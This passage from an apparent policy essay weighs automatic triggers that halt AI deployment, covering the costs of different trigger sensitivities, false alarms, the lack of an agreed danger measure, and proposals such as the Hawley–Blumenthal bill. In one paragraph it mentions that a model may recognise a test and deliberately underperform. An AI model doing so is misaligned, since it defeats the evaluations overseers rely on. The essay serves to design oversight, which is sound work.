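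| Middle (80% and 5%) | 0.4 | 4.9 | $2.2 billion | $11.8 billion |
| High (50% and 1%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | $5.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| No trigger | 2.0 | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The most sensitive trigger leads to the smallest losses when halts are short, but to almost four times the losses of having no trigger when halts are long. How cautious the trigger should be therefore depends on the length of the halt. Including the losses from justified halts would not change the order of the three sensitivity levels.

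The results in the table depend on the assumption that a few days are enough to find and fix the problem, which favors short halts. If the company manages this for only 70% of the dangerous models the trigger catches, and the rest go back into use, the low trigger level with short halts costs about $4.3 billion. That is still less than the lowest cost with long halts.

A sensitive trigger has another drawback that the table doesn't show. At the low level it halts about 21.5 models, only 1.9 of them dangerous, so roughly ten in eleven halts are false alarms. A person with the power to lift the halts would be right to do so nearly every time, and might stop reading the evidence. The company would also have a strong argument for weakening the rule. These problems are the best reason to keep the halts short and to have someone other than the company set the trigger level.

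### Without an agreed gauge

The circuit breaker works well because everyone accepts the S&P 500 as a measure of share prices. AI has no comparable index of danger. Training computation is a poor substitute, and a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A trigger based on a bad measure could do worse than a conscientious person, because it would fail in the same way every time and people might trust it too much. The capital rules are an example, since 25 banks failed without tripping them.

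This is a strong objection to the third design, so a low score should never count as proof that a model is safe. It has much less force against the other two, because a calendar can count days and a log can record whether an agent entered a system without permission. The circuit breaker also measures only the fall in prices, not whether the fall is irrational, and then gives people 15 minutes to think about it.

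An incident trigger fires only after something has gone wrong, so it is of little use if the first incident is the catastrophe, as it might be with a biological weapon. An expiring permission forces someone to look at the model before then, but the evaluator still has to judge what the tests show. For that kind of danger, an automatic trigger can only set when people must make that judgement and what happens if they don't.

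Combining several measures would improve an automatic trigger, as it improved GAO's model of bank failure. The trigger could halt deployment after a high test score, a sudden jump in scores from the previous version, or a large gap between a model's performance on tests and in ordinary work. Each extra measure gives a company more to argue about, so the rule should set the formula before anyone knows the results.

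For this reason, recent proposals mostly use dates and computation as triggers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill rightly prohibits deployment by default, but a company could lift the prohibition by taking part in the programme, whether or not its model passed the tests.

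Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research is closer to an automatic trigger, because nobody has to decide that a model is dangerous. But someone still has to decide whether the model is "significantly more powerful" than the last one, and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in several small steps. Requiring the wait for every new model above a fixed amount of training computation would remove that decision but delay some harmless models.

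Anthropic's advance decision to protect the model that became Claude Opus 4 worked in much the same way. Its trigger was the model's arrival, which nobody could dispute.
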